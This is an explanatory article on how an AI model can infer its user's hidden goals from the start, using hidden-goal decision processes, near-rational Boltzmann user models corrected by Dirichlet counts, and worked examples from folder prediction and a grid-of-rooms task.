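# How an assistant can model its user's behaviour well enough to help from the start

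## Why is a new assistant of little use at first?

In artificial intelligence, an assistant is a system that watches a person, its user, work at a task and steps in when that would save the user effort. It may be a program on a desktop computer or a robot in a kitchen. Users seldom say what they want, so the assistant has to infer their goals from their actions, which requires a model of how this particular user acts when pursuing different goals. The assistant can learn such a model by observing the user for a long time, but a new assistant has no observations yet. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which builds on a shorter 2006 paper of the same title, describes how to start with a usable model and correct it as observations arrive.

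Helping a user find a folder is a small task, but it involves most of the difficulty a new assistant faces. *Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration* (Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, 2006) describes FolderPredictor, a program that predicts which folder a Windows user wants in the dialog box for opening or saving a file. It starts the box in the folder that it predicts will leave the user the fewest clicks to make, and it offers shortcuts to two others. Each click up to a parent folder or down into a subfolder counts as one. The user needs no clicks if the box already shows the right folder, and one if either shortcut leads to it. To make its predictions, the program counts how often the user visits each folder for each task the user has named, such as a course or a grant proposal, and gives recent visits more weight.

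When the user creates a new task, the tally is empty, so the first prediction is the folder that Windows would have shown anyway. Bao and Dietterich (2010), in *FolderPredictor*, recorded two professors and two graduate students for between four months and a year. The first ten times a user opened or saved a file within a task, reaching the right folder took 1.6 clicks on average, and by the 71st to 80th time it took 0.7. One would expect such a fall from a program that learns by counting, but some of it may have another cause, since only long-running tasks reach that point, and those may be more repetitive.

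The slow start was known well before that, and *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) compared its email and calendar programs to a newly hired personal assistant, who at first "may not even be very useful". In *Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994), a program of this kind, run on one student's real mail, needed about 40 examples before it consistently had suggestions to make. Maes and Kozierok saw some benefit in the slow start, because a user who watches the program improve has time to learn how it decides and to trust it. That seems a better reason to limit what a new assistant may do than to tolerate poor predictions. Their own program already let the user set such limits, with one confidence threshold for making suggestions and a higher one for acting without asking.

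### The hidden-goal decision process

The folder search also illustrates the main terms. A *state* is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the open folder and the shortcuts on display. An *action* here is a click. The *goal* is the folder the user wants, and an *episode* starts when the dialog box opens and ends when the user reaches that folder. Anything the user wants to avoid has a negative reward, so each click has a reward of −1. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, describes a task by its states, its actions, the chances of moving from one state to another and the rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

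The *Q-value* $Q(s,a,g)$ is the expected total reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally until reaching goal $g$. Bao and colleagues drew a student's folder tree in which a course folder holds the subfolders Presentations and Homeworks. Presentations holds Part1 to Part9, and Homeworks holds Hw1 to Hw7. For example, suppose the user is in Presentations, wants Hw2 and has no shortcuts. Clicking up has a Q-value of −3 because the user must click up to the course folder, down to Homeworks and down to Hw2. Clicking into Part1 has a Q-value of −5 because the user must come back out before making the same three clicks.

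Fern and colleagues combine these pieces in a *hidden-goal MDP*, written $\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G \rangle$.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the folder search |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the states | open folder and displayed shortcuts |
| $G$ | a finite list of possible goals | every folder the user might want |
| $A$ | the user's actions | clicks |
| $A'$ | the assistant's actions, usually including *noop*, which means doing nothing | choosing three folders to offer |
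| $T(s,g,a,s')$ | the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ under goal $g$ | a click opens the folder it points to |
| $R$ | the reward for each action, given state and goal | −1 for each click by the user |
| $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ | the user's policy | how likely this user is to make a given click on the way to $g$ |
| $I_S$, $I_G$ | the probabilities of starting states and of goals | where searches begin, and how often the user wants each folder |

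The user starts each episode with a goal that stays fixed until the end. The user and assistant take turns, one action each. The assistant observes everything except the goal, and it tries to maximise the expected total reward from the user's point of view. The problem can be thought of as a set of ordinary MDPs with the same states, one for each goal, where the assistant has to find out which one it is in.

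That makes it a special case of a *partially observable* MDP, the general model for decisions in which part of the state is hidden. Later work on robots uses the same division. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) applies it to machines that a person partly steers, treating the surroundings as known and only the user's goal as uncertain. *NOPA* (2023) uses a closely related model for helpers in the home, though its equations allow the goal to change during the task.

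The model is manageable because it assumes a lot, including a complete list of goals in advance. Fern and colleagues admit that they do not know how to learn such a list from observation, since goals, unlike states and actions, cannot be observed directly. Still, a designer can often write down a useful list. For the folder search, Fern and colleagues used all 226 folders in the hierarchy, whereas the original FolderPredictor considered only folders the user had visited before and the folders above them, so it could not predict a visit to a new one.

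The assistant must also see the user's actions, or at least the change from one state to the next. If it sees only the change, the assistant can sum over the actions that might have produced that change.

The assumption about the user's policy is stronger, because the policy can depend only on the current state and the goal. A user who has just looked in Part3, failed to find the file and returned to Presentations is in the same state as before, so the model gives a second click on Part3 the same probability as the first, even though real users remember where they have looked. The definition does not, however, require the user to act sensibly.

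Finally, the user acts as if the assistant had no intentions. The shortcuts are part of the state, so the user can react to them, but the user does not wonder why the assistant chose those three or click on something just to give it a hint. To keep the goal fixed, Fern and colleagues had to tell people in the 2006 experiments which goal to pursue, because participants in earlier informal trials had changed their minds halfway.

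Much of this model is available on the first day. The environment (the states, the actions and their effects) is usually the same for every user. For example, a folder hierarchy responds to clicks in the same way whoever is clicking. A new assistant lacks $\pi$, the way this user acts, and $I_G$, how often this user wants each thing.

### Why inferring the goal depends on the policy

An assistant has to learn on two timescales. It infers the user's goal afresh in each episode, while it builds up knowledge of the user's policy over many episodes. The two are easy to confuse because the assistant learns both from the same clicks.

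Goal inference follows Bayes' rule. The assistant begins the episode with the probabilities in $I_G$. Each time the user takes an action $a$ in state $s$, it updates the probability of every goal:

$$P(g \mid O_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(g \mid O_{t-1})\, \pi(a \mid s, g)$$

Here $O_t$ stands for the observations up to step $t$, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. These probabilities over goals are called the *goal posterior*. Each update raises the probability of goals that make the observed action likely and lowers the probability of the others.

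Suppose the user is in Presentations again and the only candidate goals are Part1, Part2 and Hw2, each with a probability of one third. This user clicks up 90% of the time when the goal is Hw2 and 5% of the time when it is either of the others. For an assistant that knows this, one click up raises the posterior for Hw2 to 0.90. An assistant with no model of the user's behaviour learns nothing from the same click. Ten actions are possible in Presentations, nine subfolders and the way up, so it assigns each a probability of 0.1 whatever the goal. Every goal's probability is multiplied by the same factor, and the posterior stays at one third each. The same happens with every later click, so this assistant is as uncertain at the end of the episode as it was at the start.

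A wrong policy does more damage than an empty one. Some people go back to the top of the tree before every search, out of habit. For such a user, a click on the way up is equally likely under all three goals, so it carries no information. An assistant with the 90% and 5% figures would still give Hw2 a probability of 0.90. The rule is sound, but an inaccurate $\pi$ makes its result inaccurate.

The assistant should not update its beliefs about the user's goal based on its own actions, because they come from its own rule for acting and are not evidence of what the user wants. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a tempting mistake, in which an assistant that has so far done nothing takes its idleness as evidence that the user must have one of the goals for which help is unnecessary. Fern and colleagues leave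 the posterior unchanged after every step that does not involve a user action.

### Learning the policy by counting

To learn the policy, the assistant needs to know which goal lay behind each action, and this it usually finds out at the end. Once the user arrives at a folder, the assistant can label all the clicks of that episode with the folder as their goal and store them. (An episode that the user abandons leaves no label.) The simplest estimate of the policy is then a frequency:

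$$\hat\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{N(s,a,g)}{N(s,g)}$$

The denominator is the number of times the assistant has seen the user in state $s$ with goal $g$, and the numerator is the number of those times in which the user chose $a$. These ratios give the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. This method requires no theory of the user. It converges to the true policy given enough visits to every state under every goal, and Fern and colleagues object only to how long that takes.

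Their test world is a grid of rooms in which the assistant opens doors for a user fetching things like wood or gold. The grid has 49 squares, and in each square either one of four doors is open or none is, which makes 49 × 5 = 245 states. The user has nine actions: opening a door in any of four directions, moving in any of four directions, and picking something up. The nine probabilities in each state must sum to one, so eight of them are free. The assistant would therefore have to estimate 245 × 8 = 1,960 numbers for each goal, or 5,880 for three goals.

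By comparison, one person provides little data in a session. The 2006 paper's results add up to between 50 and 77 doors that each of its twelve participants opened unaided. Including moves and pick-ups would bring the number of observed actions to a few hundred at most, spread over all the goals. Real folder data are no richer, since the 810 requests that Fern and colleagues used average fewer than four for each of the 226 folders.

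The figure of 1,960 overstates the need somewhat, because every trial in the grid began in the centre square and a user on the way to the gold has no reason to visit most of the others. The assistant therefore gathers observations first in the states that matter most. Even in those states, a precise estimate can take many observations. A standard result, which *Efficient average-case population recovery in the presence of insertions and deletions* (2019) restates, is that observed frequencies over $N$ outcomes come within a distance $\kappa$ of the true probabilities after on the order of $N/\kappa^2$ samples, where the distance is the largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes. With nine actions and an allowed error of 0.1, that is on the order of 900 visits to a single state under a single goal, and halving the error takes four times as many.

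This guarantee covers the worst case, and people doing familiar tasks are rarely that erratic. If a user always does the same thing in a given state, one visit is enough to get the estimate right. The harder problem is that counting what the user does in one state doesn't improve the estimate for any other. An assistant that has seen the user walk east towards the gold from ten different squares has learned nothing about the eleventh. The email program of 1994 partly avoided this by comparing each new message with the most similar old ones, so it did not need an exact repeat, but it still needed 40 examples.

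### What a zero does, and what adding one repairs

Few observations also mean many zero counts, which the update rule handles badly. Suppose the user has visited a state five times with gold as the goal and opened the north door each time. On the sixth visit, the user wants gold again but opens the east door. The estimated probability of that action is 0/5, so the posterior for gold becomes zero. Since every later update multiplies the old posterior, no later action can raise it above zero during that episode, even if the user walks straight up to the gold. If the action has a zero count under every goal, $Z$ is also zero and the posterior is undefined. In a state the user has never visited under some goal, the estimated probability is 0/0, which is undefined too.

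The same trouble is well known from language, where a model that predicts words by counting will meet perfectly good phrases that its training text happened not to contain. In *N-gram Language Models* (2026), a textbook chapter, Jurafsky and Martin point out that one such zero makes the probability of an entire text zero. The oldest remedy is the *Laplace correction*, which adds one imaginary observation, or *pseudo-count*, to every possible outcome. Applied to the user's policy it gives

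$$\hat\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{N(s,a,g)+1}{N(s,g)+|A|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of user actions. Fern and colleagues mention the correction only for the goal probabilities $I_G$, but nothing prevents its use here. In the example, the east door now has a probability of 1/14, or about 0.07, and gold survives the surprise.

Adding one to every count also lowers the estimated probability of the north door, which the user chose five times out of five, from 1 to 6/14, or 0.43. The distortion grows with the number of possible outcomes. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, adding one to the count for each of 1,446 words lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. Adding less than one reduces the distortion.

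However, no choice of amount helps in a state the user has never visited. Every action there gets a probability of 1/9 whatever the goal, so the posterior does not change. If the assistant has records of the state for some goals but not others, the update can be worse than none. Suppose the user made those five visits on the way to gold and none on the way to wood, but the north door is the shortest way to both. When the user opens it again, the corrected estimates are 0.43 for gold and 0.11 for wood. The update therefore favours gold by nearly four to one, only because the assistant has more records of trips to gold.

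The assistant would have avoided that mistake if it had used the layout of the grid, which it had before the user's first move. The layout shows that the north door lies on the way to the wood. The Laplace correction doesn't use this information and gives one pseudo-count to each step, whether it leads towards the goal or away from it. Fern and colleagues instead give more pseudo-counts to the actions that a nearly rational user would prefer.

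## How can an assumption of near-rational behaviour replace missing data?

To decide which actions deserve more pseudo-counts before it has observed the user, the assistant needs a general expectation of how people behave. Fern and colleagues assume that the user is "close to rational", meaning that the better an action serves the user's goal, the more likely the user is to take it. They call the resulting method *model-based bootstrapping* because the assistant derives its starting model of the user from its model of the task. The assumption suits tasks that are easy to understand but tedious to carry out, such as navigating one's own folders, where most people can see the shortest route but want help with the clicking. It suits beginners at chess much less, because they often cannot tell a good move from a bad one.

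### From the task to a policy

This example returns to the grid of rooms, with the user in the centre square and no blocked squares nearby. The gold is two squares north and one east, the wood is two north and one west, and the food is two south and one west. Opening a door and walking through it counts here as a single action with a reward of −1, which keeps the numbers small and gives the user only four actions to choose from.

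The first step is to take the assistant out of the task. This leaves an ordinary MDP for each goal, in which the user has to open every door alone. The assistant then solves each MDP for its Q-values, which satisfy

$$Q(s,a,g) = R(s,g,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,g,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the expected value of the best continuation. The usual way to solve such equations is *dynamic programming*, which starts with a guess for every Q-value and repeatedly recomputes the right-hand side for every state and action until the values stop changing. In the grid, this amounts to counting doors outwards from the goal. The gold is three doors away. Going north or east leaves two more doors to open, so both actions have a Q-value of −3. Going south or west leaves four more, so both have a Q-value of −5.

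A perfectly rational user would never go south or west on the way to the gold. An assistant that took this literally would give those actions a probability of zero, and one stray step would rule out the gold for the rest of the episode. Fern and colleagues therefore use a *Boltzmann policy*, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\exp(K\,Q(s,a,g))}{Z(s,g)}$$

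Here $Z(s,g)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all actions, and $K$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With $K = 1$, the exponentials are 0.0498 for north and east and 0.0067 for south and west. Dividing each by their sum, 0.113, gives probabilities of about 0.44 each for north and east and 0.06 each for south and west.

Two terms in the 2014 article can mislead a reader who wants to implement this. The article defines $Q$ as an expected *cost*, but a rational user maximises $Q$, so the formula works only if costs are entered as negative rewards. Entering them as positive numbers, 3 and 5, would produce a user who prefers the long way round, with probabilities of 0.06 for north and 0.44 for south. The article also calls $K$ a temperature constant, but it is the inverse of a temperature. A larger $K$ means a more rational user, whereas in physics, where the Boltzmann distribution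 comes from, a higher temperature means more randomness.

Adding the same amount to all the Q-values for a goal leaves the policy unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division. If the gold were thirty doors away instead of three, with north and east still the shortest ways, the four probabilities would be the same. The assistant therefore considers only how much worse each action is than the best one available, and doesn't treat a goal as less likely because it is far away.

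The starting model also covers some of the user's reactions to help, because the state records which door is open. If the assistant has already opened the north door, a user who goes north has no door to open now and two to open later, so the Q-value of going north rises to −2 and its probability to 0.68. However, because the assistant is left out of the task, the Q-values describe a user who expects no further help.

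### Inferring a goal on the first day

These probabilities are all the assistant needs for the goal update. Suppose that gold and food are equally likely and the user goes north. That step has a probability of 0.44 if the user wants gold and 0.06 if the user wants food, so the posterior for gold rises from 0.50 to

$$\frac{0.44}{0.44 + 0.06} = 0.88$$

The assistant has never seen this user before, but it still draws a fairly confident conclusion from one step. If wood is a third candidate, the assistant cannot tell it from gold after the same step, because north is equally good for both. The posterior becomes 0.47 for gold, 0.47 for wood and 0.06 for food. A second step, to the east, raises gold to 0.87.

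The folder search works the same way. Under a Boltzmann policy with $K = 1$, the user's click up from Presentations raises the probability of Hw2 from one third to 0.79. An assistant that knows this user's habits would reach a higher probability, 0.90, but the Boltzmann policy requires no earlier observations of the user.

### Correcting the starting model

If the assistant used only the Boltzmann policy, it would make the same predictions after a year as on the first day. To let observations correct it, Fern and colleagues treat the user's true action probabilities as unknown and describe the assistant's beliefs about them with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a probability distribution over lists of numbers that sum to one. Each combination of state and goal has its own. For the probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ of the $n$ actions, its density is proportional to

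$$\pi_1^{\alpha_1 - 1}\,\pi_2^{\alpha_2 - 1} \cdots \pi_n^{\alpha_n - 1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \alpha_0\,\hat\pi(a_i \mid s,g)$$

The pseudo-counts $\alpha_i$ add up to $\alpha_0$, the number of imaginary visits the starting model counts as. The Boltzmann policy divides these visits among the actions.

Suppose the assistant then sees the user take action $a_i$ a total of $N_i$ times in this state. The probability of that record is proportional to $\pi_1^{N_1} \cdots \pi_n^{N_n}$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the density above, the exponents add, and the result is another Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_i + N_i$. The update is therefore just addition. The mean of the new distribution serves as the user model:

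$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\alpha_0\,\hat\pi(a \mid s,g) + N(s,a,g)}{\alpha_0 + N(s,g)}$$

Suppose that $\alpha_0$ is 10 and that the user, on five trips to the gold, has gone north from the centre square every time.

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value for gold | −3 | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| Starting model, $K = 1$ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Pseudo-counts, $\alpha_0 = 10$ | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
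| Observed actions | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Updated user model | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Counting alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the sixth trip, the updated model assigns a probability of 0.29 to a step east and 0.04 to a step south, so neither step would rule out the gold.

The Laplace correction is a special case of this update, with $K$ set to zero, which makes all actions equally likely, and $\alpha_0$ set to the number of actions, which gives each action one pseudo-count. A positive $K$ reduces the bias towards goals with more records. If the assistant has seen the five trips to the gold but none to the wood, a step north favours gold by almost three to one under the Laplace correction. With the Boltzmann starting model, which gives north a probability of 0.44 when the goal is wood, the ratio falls to 1.4 to one.

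Fern and colleagues allow either the mean or the mode (the most probable value) of the Dirichlet distribution as the estimate. The mean seems better because it is exactly the probability that the assistant should give to the user's next action, given its uncertainty about the policy. The mode can also bring back zero probabilities. When an action's parameter is below one, as for south and west here, the density grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero, so the mode sets that probability to zero.

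When the user really is nearly rational, these corrections mainly teach the assistant which of several equally good actions the user prefers. North and east have the same Q-value, so no value of $K$ can make one more likely than the other, and only observation shows that this user goes north first. The assistant can then use this preference to infer the goal. For example, suppose the user has also made five trips to the wood and gone west first every time. A step north now has a probability of 0.63 if the goal is gold and 0.29 if it is wood. If the two goals were equally likely before the step, the probability of gold rises to 0.68, whereas the starting model would have left it at 0.50. Some participants in the grid experiments did have such preferences, and always took the same path to a goal whatever the assistant did.

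### What K and α₀ trade off

With a large $K$, the assistant infers goals quickly but is easier to mislead. The table shows the probabilities in the centre square for different values of $K$, and the posterior for gold after one step north if gold and food were equally likely at first.

| $K$ | North or east, each | South or west, each | Posterior for gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
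| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

If a user who wants gold absent-mindedly goes south, the same figures apply to food, so with $K = 2$ the assistant is 98% sure of the wrong goal. One step back north restores even odds at any value of $K$, but the assistant may already have acted.

The right $K$ also depends on the units of reward. If each door subtracted 10 points instead of 1, the gaps between Q-values would be ten times as large, and $K = 1$ would describe an almost perfect user. A designer therefore cannot simply reuse one task's $K$ in another.

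The other number, $\alpha_0$, determines how fast observations displace the starting model. The updated estimate is a weighted average in which the starting model has a weight of $\alpha_0/(\alpha_0 + N)$ after $N$ visits, so the observations and the starting model have equal weight when $N$ equals $\alpha_0$. After five trips north out of five, the estimate for north is 0.91 with $\alpha_0 = 1$, 0.63 with $\alpha_0 = 10$ and 0.47 with $\alpha_0 = 100$. A small $\alpha_0$ makes the estimate respond quickly to accidents as well as habits. If the user's first trip happens to begin with a step west, the estimate for west rises from 0.06 to 0.53 with $\alpha_0 = 1$, but only to 0.15 with $\alpha_0 = 10$.

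The assistant's starting estimate depends on $K$, but if that estimate is wrong, how long the assistant takes to correct it depends almost entirely on $\alpha_0$. Suppose the user always goes west on the way to the gold, for a reason the Q-values leave out. With $K = 1$ and $\alpha_0 = 10$, the assistant needs nine trips before it gives west a probability above one half. Raising $K$ to 3 increases that to ten trips, while raising $\alpha_0$ to 100 instead increases it to 89.

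Ideally, $\alpha_0$ would reflect how much users differ from the Boltzmann policy, but a designer can't know this without data from several users. Participants in the grid experiments took so few actions that hardly any combination of square and goal could have received ten visits, so even an $\alpha_0$ of 10 would have made the starting model outweigh the observations almost everywhere.

Neither paper includes the values used. In 2006 Fern and colleagues named the Boltzmann distribution and said that they updated the prior from observations, but they gave no formula, no $K$ and no measure of the prior's strength. In 2014 Fern and colleagues added the formula, the Dirichlet distribution and $\alpha_0$, again without numbers. According to both papers, the prior was good enough for the assistant to be useful immediately, but a reader can't tell from either whether that took careful tuning.

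### Where the Boltzmann policy comes from

The formula is much older than its use in assistants. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for how the probability of choosing an option should depend on the other options available. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) restates his theory in modern form. The theory assumes that every option has some chance of being chosen over any other, and that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available. If someone picks tea over coffee two times out of three, the odds between tea and coffee stay at two to one when milk is also available.

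The exponential form follows in a few lines. Choose any option $c$ as a reference, and let $v(a)$ be the logarithm of the odds of choosing $a$ over $c$. Since the odds are the same in every menu, the probability of $a$ divided by the probability of $c$ is always $e^{v(a)}$. All the probabilities in a menu $A$ must sum to one, so

$$p(a, A) = \frac{e^{v(a)}}{\sum_{b \in A} e^{v(b)}}$$

Choosing a different reference option would add the same constant to every $v$ and leave the probabilities unchanged, just as adding a constant to all the Q-values does.

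Luce's theorem only partly justifies the Boltzmann policy. Any positive number can be written as an exponential, so the theorem guarantees that some scale $v$ exists, but not that $v(a)$ is $K$ times the expected reward. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More* that this is a further assumption, which turns Luce's rule into what psychologists call the Luce–Shepard rule. Roboticists then applied that rule to whole paths of movement and named it the Boltzmann model.

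A second derivation gives $K$ a more concrete meaning. Suppose the user estimates the value of each action with some random error and then takes the one that looks best. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a theory in 1927, with normally distributed errors. If the errors follow a *double exponential* distribution instead, the choice probabilities are exactly Luce's. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that no other distribution of independent errors has this property once people choose among three options as well as two. Each estimate's error has a standard deviation of about $1.28/K$. With $K = 1$ in the grid, the user misjudges the length of each route by about 1.3 doors, which seems a lot for someone looking at a map of 49 squares. With $K = 3$, the error is 0.4 doors.

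In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the size of a person's error depends on how long they have to decide. With no time, the options' values have no influence, and with unlimited time the person always picks one of the best options, so a hurried user should have a lower $K$ than a relaxed one. The formula also includes a fixed bias for each option. Between two options of equal value, this bias alone determines the odds, however long the person thinks. It plays much the same role as a habit of going north first, which Fern and colleagues rely on the counts to capture.

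The Boltzmann model assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, so it can overestimate how often people choose a kind of option that has more near-copies than the others. In an online study by Bobu and colleagues, 47.5% of participants chose the left of two equally short routes around an obstacle. Another 37 people saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, because there were now three ways to go right, but it fell only to 41%. Duplicates do no harm when every kind of option has the same number of copies. In Yellott's example, someone offered several identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk should choose coffee as often as someone offered one cup of each, and Luce's rule predicts this.

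Folders often offer one good action and many bad ones. A user in Presentations who wants Hw2 has one good action, clicking up, with a Q-value of −3, and nine bad ones, opening the folders Part1 to Part9, with Q-values of −5. With $K = 1$, clicking up has a probability of 0.45 and the nine wrong folders share the other 0.55. Under this model, a user who knows where the file is still opens a wrong folder more often than not. If Presentations had only two subfolders, the probability of clicking up would be 0.79. Raising $K$ to 3 increases that probability to 0.98 even with nine subfolders, which suggests that a designer should check $K$ against the states with the most actions.

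### Inverse planning

Using this policy to infer goals also comes from research on how people understand each other. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed that an observer assumes other people plan sensibly and works backwards from their actions to their goals, which they called *inverse planning*. Their formula for the actions is the Boltzmann policy, with $\beta$ in place of $K$, and they apply Bayes' rule to it much as an assistant does. Like Fern and colleagues, they prefer this approach because methods that learn a separate policy for each goal from examples need many observations, and what those methods learn stops being valid when the surroundings change. If someone blocks a corridor, an assistant with a model of the task can solve it again to get a new starting model, whereas its old counts still describe the old layout.

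The version by Baker and colleagues differs in assuming that the user will go on making mistakes at the same rate, whereas Fern and colleagues compute the value of an action as if the user will act optimally from then on. Under the first assumption, a short path on which a slip would have serious consequences gets a lower value than a slightly longer, safer one. This is more consistent, since a user with a low $\beta$ will not become perfect after the next step, but the values have to be recomputed whenever $\beta$ changes. The Q-values of Fern and colleagues do not depend on $K$, so a designer can solve the task once and try as many values of $K$ as needed.

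*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested the idea on people. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was at various points along the way. Their ratings depended on the maze's layout as well as the dot's movement. When the dot went around a wall, participants rated one of the goals less likely if the wall had a gap, because a dot heading for that goal could have taken the shorter route through it. An assistant that only counts moves could not make that distinction in a maze it had never seen.

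The best-fitting model in that experiment had a $\beta$ of 2.0, with a cost of 1 for each straight step. It also allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, and it matched the ratings better than a model with a fixed goal. This $\beta$ is one of the few published values a designer could start from, and in the grid of rooms it would give each good action a probability of 0.49 and each bad one 0.01. However, it describes how observers interpret movement, and the people an assistant watches may act more or less rationally than observers expect. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off for $\beta$ as for $K$. A high value fits direct paths very well and erratic ones very badly, while a low value fits most paths moderately well and none closely.

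### What the corrections leave out

Each combination of state and goal has its own Dirichlet distribution, so a correction in one state changes nothing in any other, just as with plain counting. This matters less here because, in a square where it has never seen the user, the assistant can still infer from the Q-values that the user will probably go north or east. It is missing only the user's habit of going north first.

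A later method removes this separation. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that an ordinary Boltzmann model, without Dirichlet counts, learns nothing from past behaviour once the goal is known. In their example, a commuter takes route A four days running although route B is shorter, and the model still predicts route B on the fifth day. Fern and colleagues' counts would handle this case because the commuter starts from the same state every morning, but they would not help if the commuter started from a different street.

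Laidlaw and Dragan instead put the prior on whole policies. The probability of a policy is proportional to $\exp(\beta J(\pi))$, where $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each observed action makes some policies more probable and others less. Because a policy covers every state, a single action can change the predictions in all states. In one of their examples, a person carries apples back and forth past an obstacle. After a few steps, the model predicts which side of the obstacle the person will take on later trips.

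Fern and colleagues' method needs only addition, while Laidlaw and Dragan's requires a much harder calculation. They have to train a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into a policy, and then infer which numbers best fit the person. Both methods assume that the user is not far from optimal, and neither works well for someone whose behaviour is.

Like plain counting, the Dirichlet update can only be made once the end of the episode reveals the goal, so the user model stays fixed until then, however oddly the user behaves. That goal can also be the wrong label for earlier steps. If a user sets out for the food, changes course after two steps and fetches the gold, the assistant records the first two steps as steps towards the gold. It could instead divide each count among the goals according to its own posterior, but then any mistakes in the user model would distort the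 data that should correct them.

Finally, the task has to be small enough to solve. A computer can work out the grid's 6,615 Q-values (245 × 9 × 3) in almost no time, and one solution serves every user. The work grows at most polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states multiplies with each thing a state has to record. In the folder task, a state consists of the open folder and three recommended ones, which gives about 1.3 billion combinations by the formula in the 2014 article. When an exact solution is impractical, the article suggests approximate methods, task-specific shortcuts, or algorithms that rely on most actions affecting only a small part of the state.

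A large state space can also prevent the assistant from correcting its starting model. In one of the test tasks, a cooking game, the state includes the location of every ingredient and the history of actions. Fern and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the assistant updated its model of the user after each successful trial of this game. According to the 2014 article, which describes a version with eight recipes instead of seven, the state space was too large for that, so the assistant kept its starting model throughout. It also kept its starting model in the folder task, so observations of the user corrected the model in only one of the article's three test tasks, the grid of rooms.

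## How does the assistant choose an action when it is unsure of the goal?

After the user's first step north in the grid of rooms, the assistant gives gold a probability of 0.88 and food 0.12. It still has to decide which door to open, or whether to open one at all. If it knew the goal, this would be an ordinary planning problem, and Fern and colleagues start from that easier problem. For each goal they define an *assistant MDP*, in which every step consists of an action by the assistant followed by the user's response, as the user model predicts it. Solving this MDP gives $Q_g(s,a')$, the expected total reward when the assistant takes action $a'$ now and gives the best possible help towards $g$ from then on. (The Q-values behind the starting model were different, because they described a user working alone.)

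The assistant then averages these values, weighting each goal by its posterior probability, and takes the action with the highest average:

$$H(s,a',O_t) = \sum_g P(g \mid O_t)\, Q_g(s,a')$$

This rule is the *QMDP heuristic*, so named because it borrows its Q-values from ordinary MDPs.

### When doing nothing is best

In Fern and colleagues' grid, a wrongly opened door requires no extra actions from the user, so the assistant never has a reason to choose noop. Suppose instead that the user must take two actions to shut a wrong door before any other will open. Each user action has a reward of −1. To keep the sums short, assume the user walks through any open door that helps and otherwise takes the shortest route.

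If the assistant does nothing, the user opens the next door alone and the assistant opens all the others, for a total of −1. If the assistant opens a useful door, the total is 0. If it opens a wrong one, the user spends two actions shutting it and one opening another, for a total of −3.

| Assistant's action | Value if the goal is gold | Value if the goal is food | Average at 0.50 and 0.50 | Average at 0.88 and 0.12 |
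|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open a door towards the gold | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.36 |
| Open a door towards the food | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.64 |

At the start, when the two goals are equally likely, the assistant's best action is to do nothing (noop). After the user has taken one step north, opening a door towards the gold is clearly better. Opening a door becomes the better choice once the probability that it is the right one passes two thirds, because a right door saves one action and a wrong one wastes two. Users of the 1993 email program had to set its confidence thresholds by hand, whereas here the threshold follows from the number of actions saved or wasted.

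The assistant can help without knowing the goal. When wood is added as a third possible goal, the same step north gives gold and wood a probability of 0.47 each and food 0.06. No goal reaches 0.5, but the next door north of the user's new square is on a shortest route to both the gold and the wood. Opening it has an average value of −0.18, which is better than in the two-goal case, where the assistant was 88% sure of the goal.

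The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* uses the same rule but also takes spoken requests into account. In one puzzle, a person collecting gems asks for a red door to be unlocked, and there are two red doors. One gives access to both the blue and the green gem, so the assistant unlocks that one. Over 30 such puzzles, 97% of the helpful actions it selected were right, compared with 83% for the 100 people who judged the same puzzles.

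### Saving computation with rollout

The assistant MDPs contain the user model, so every correction to the model changes them. Solving them all again after each episode can take too long. Fern and colleagues suggest either recomputing the values that a correction affects most first, or keeping the starting user model for this part of the calculation.

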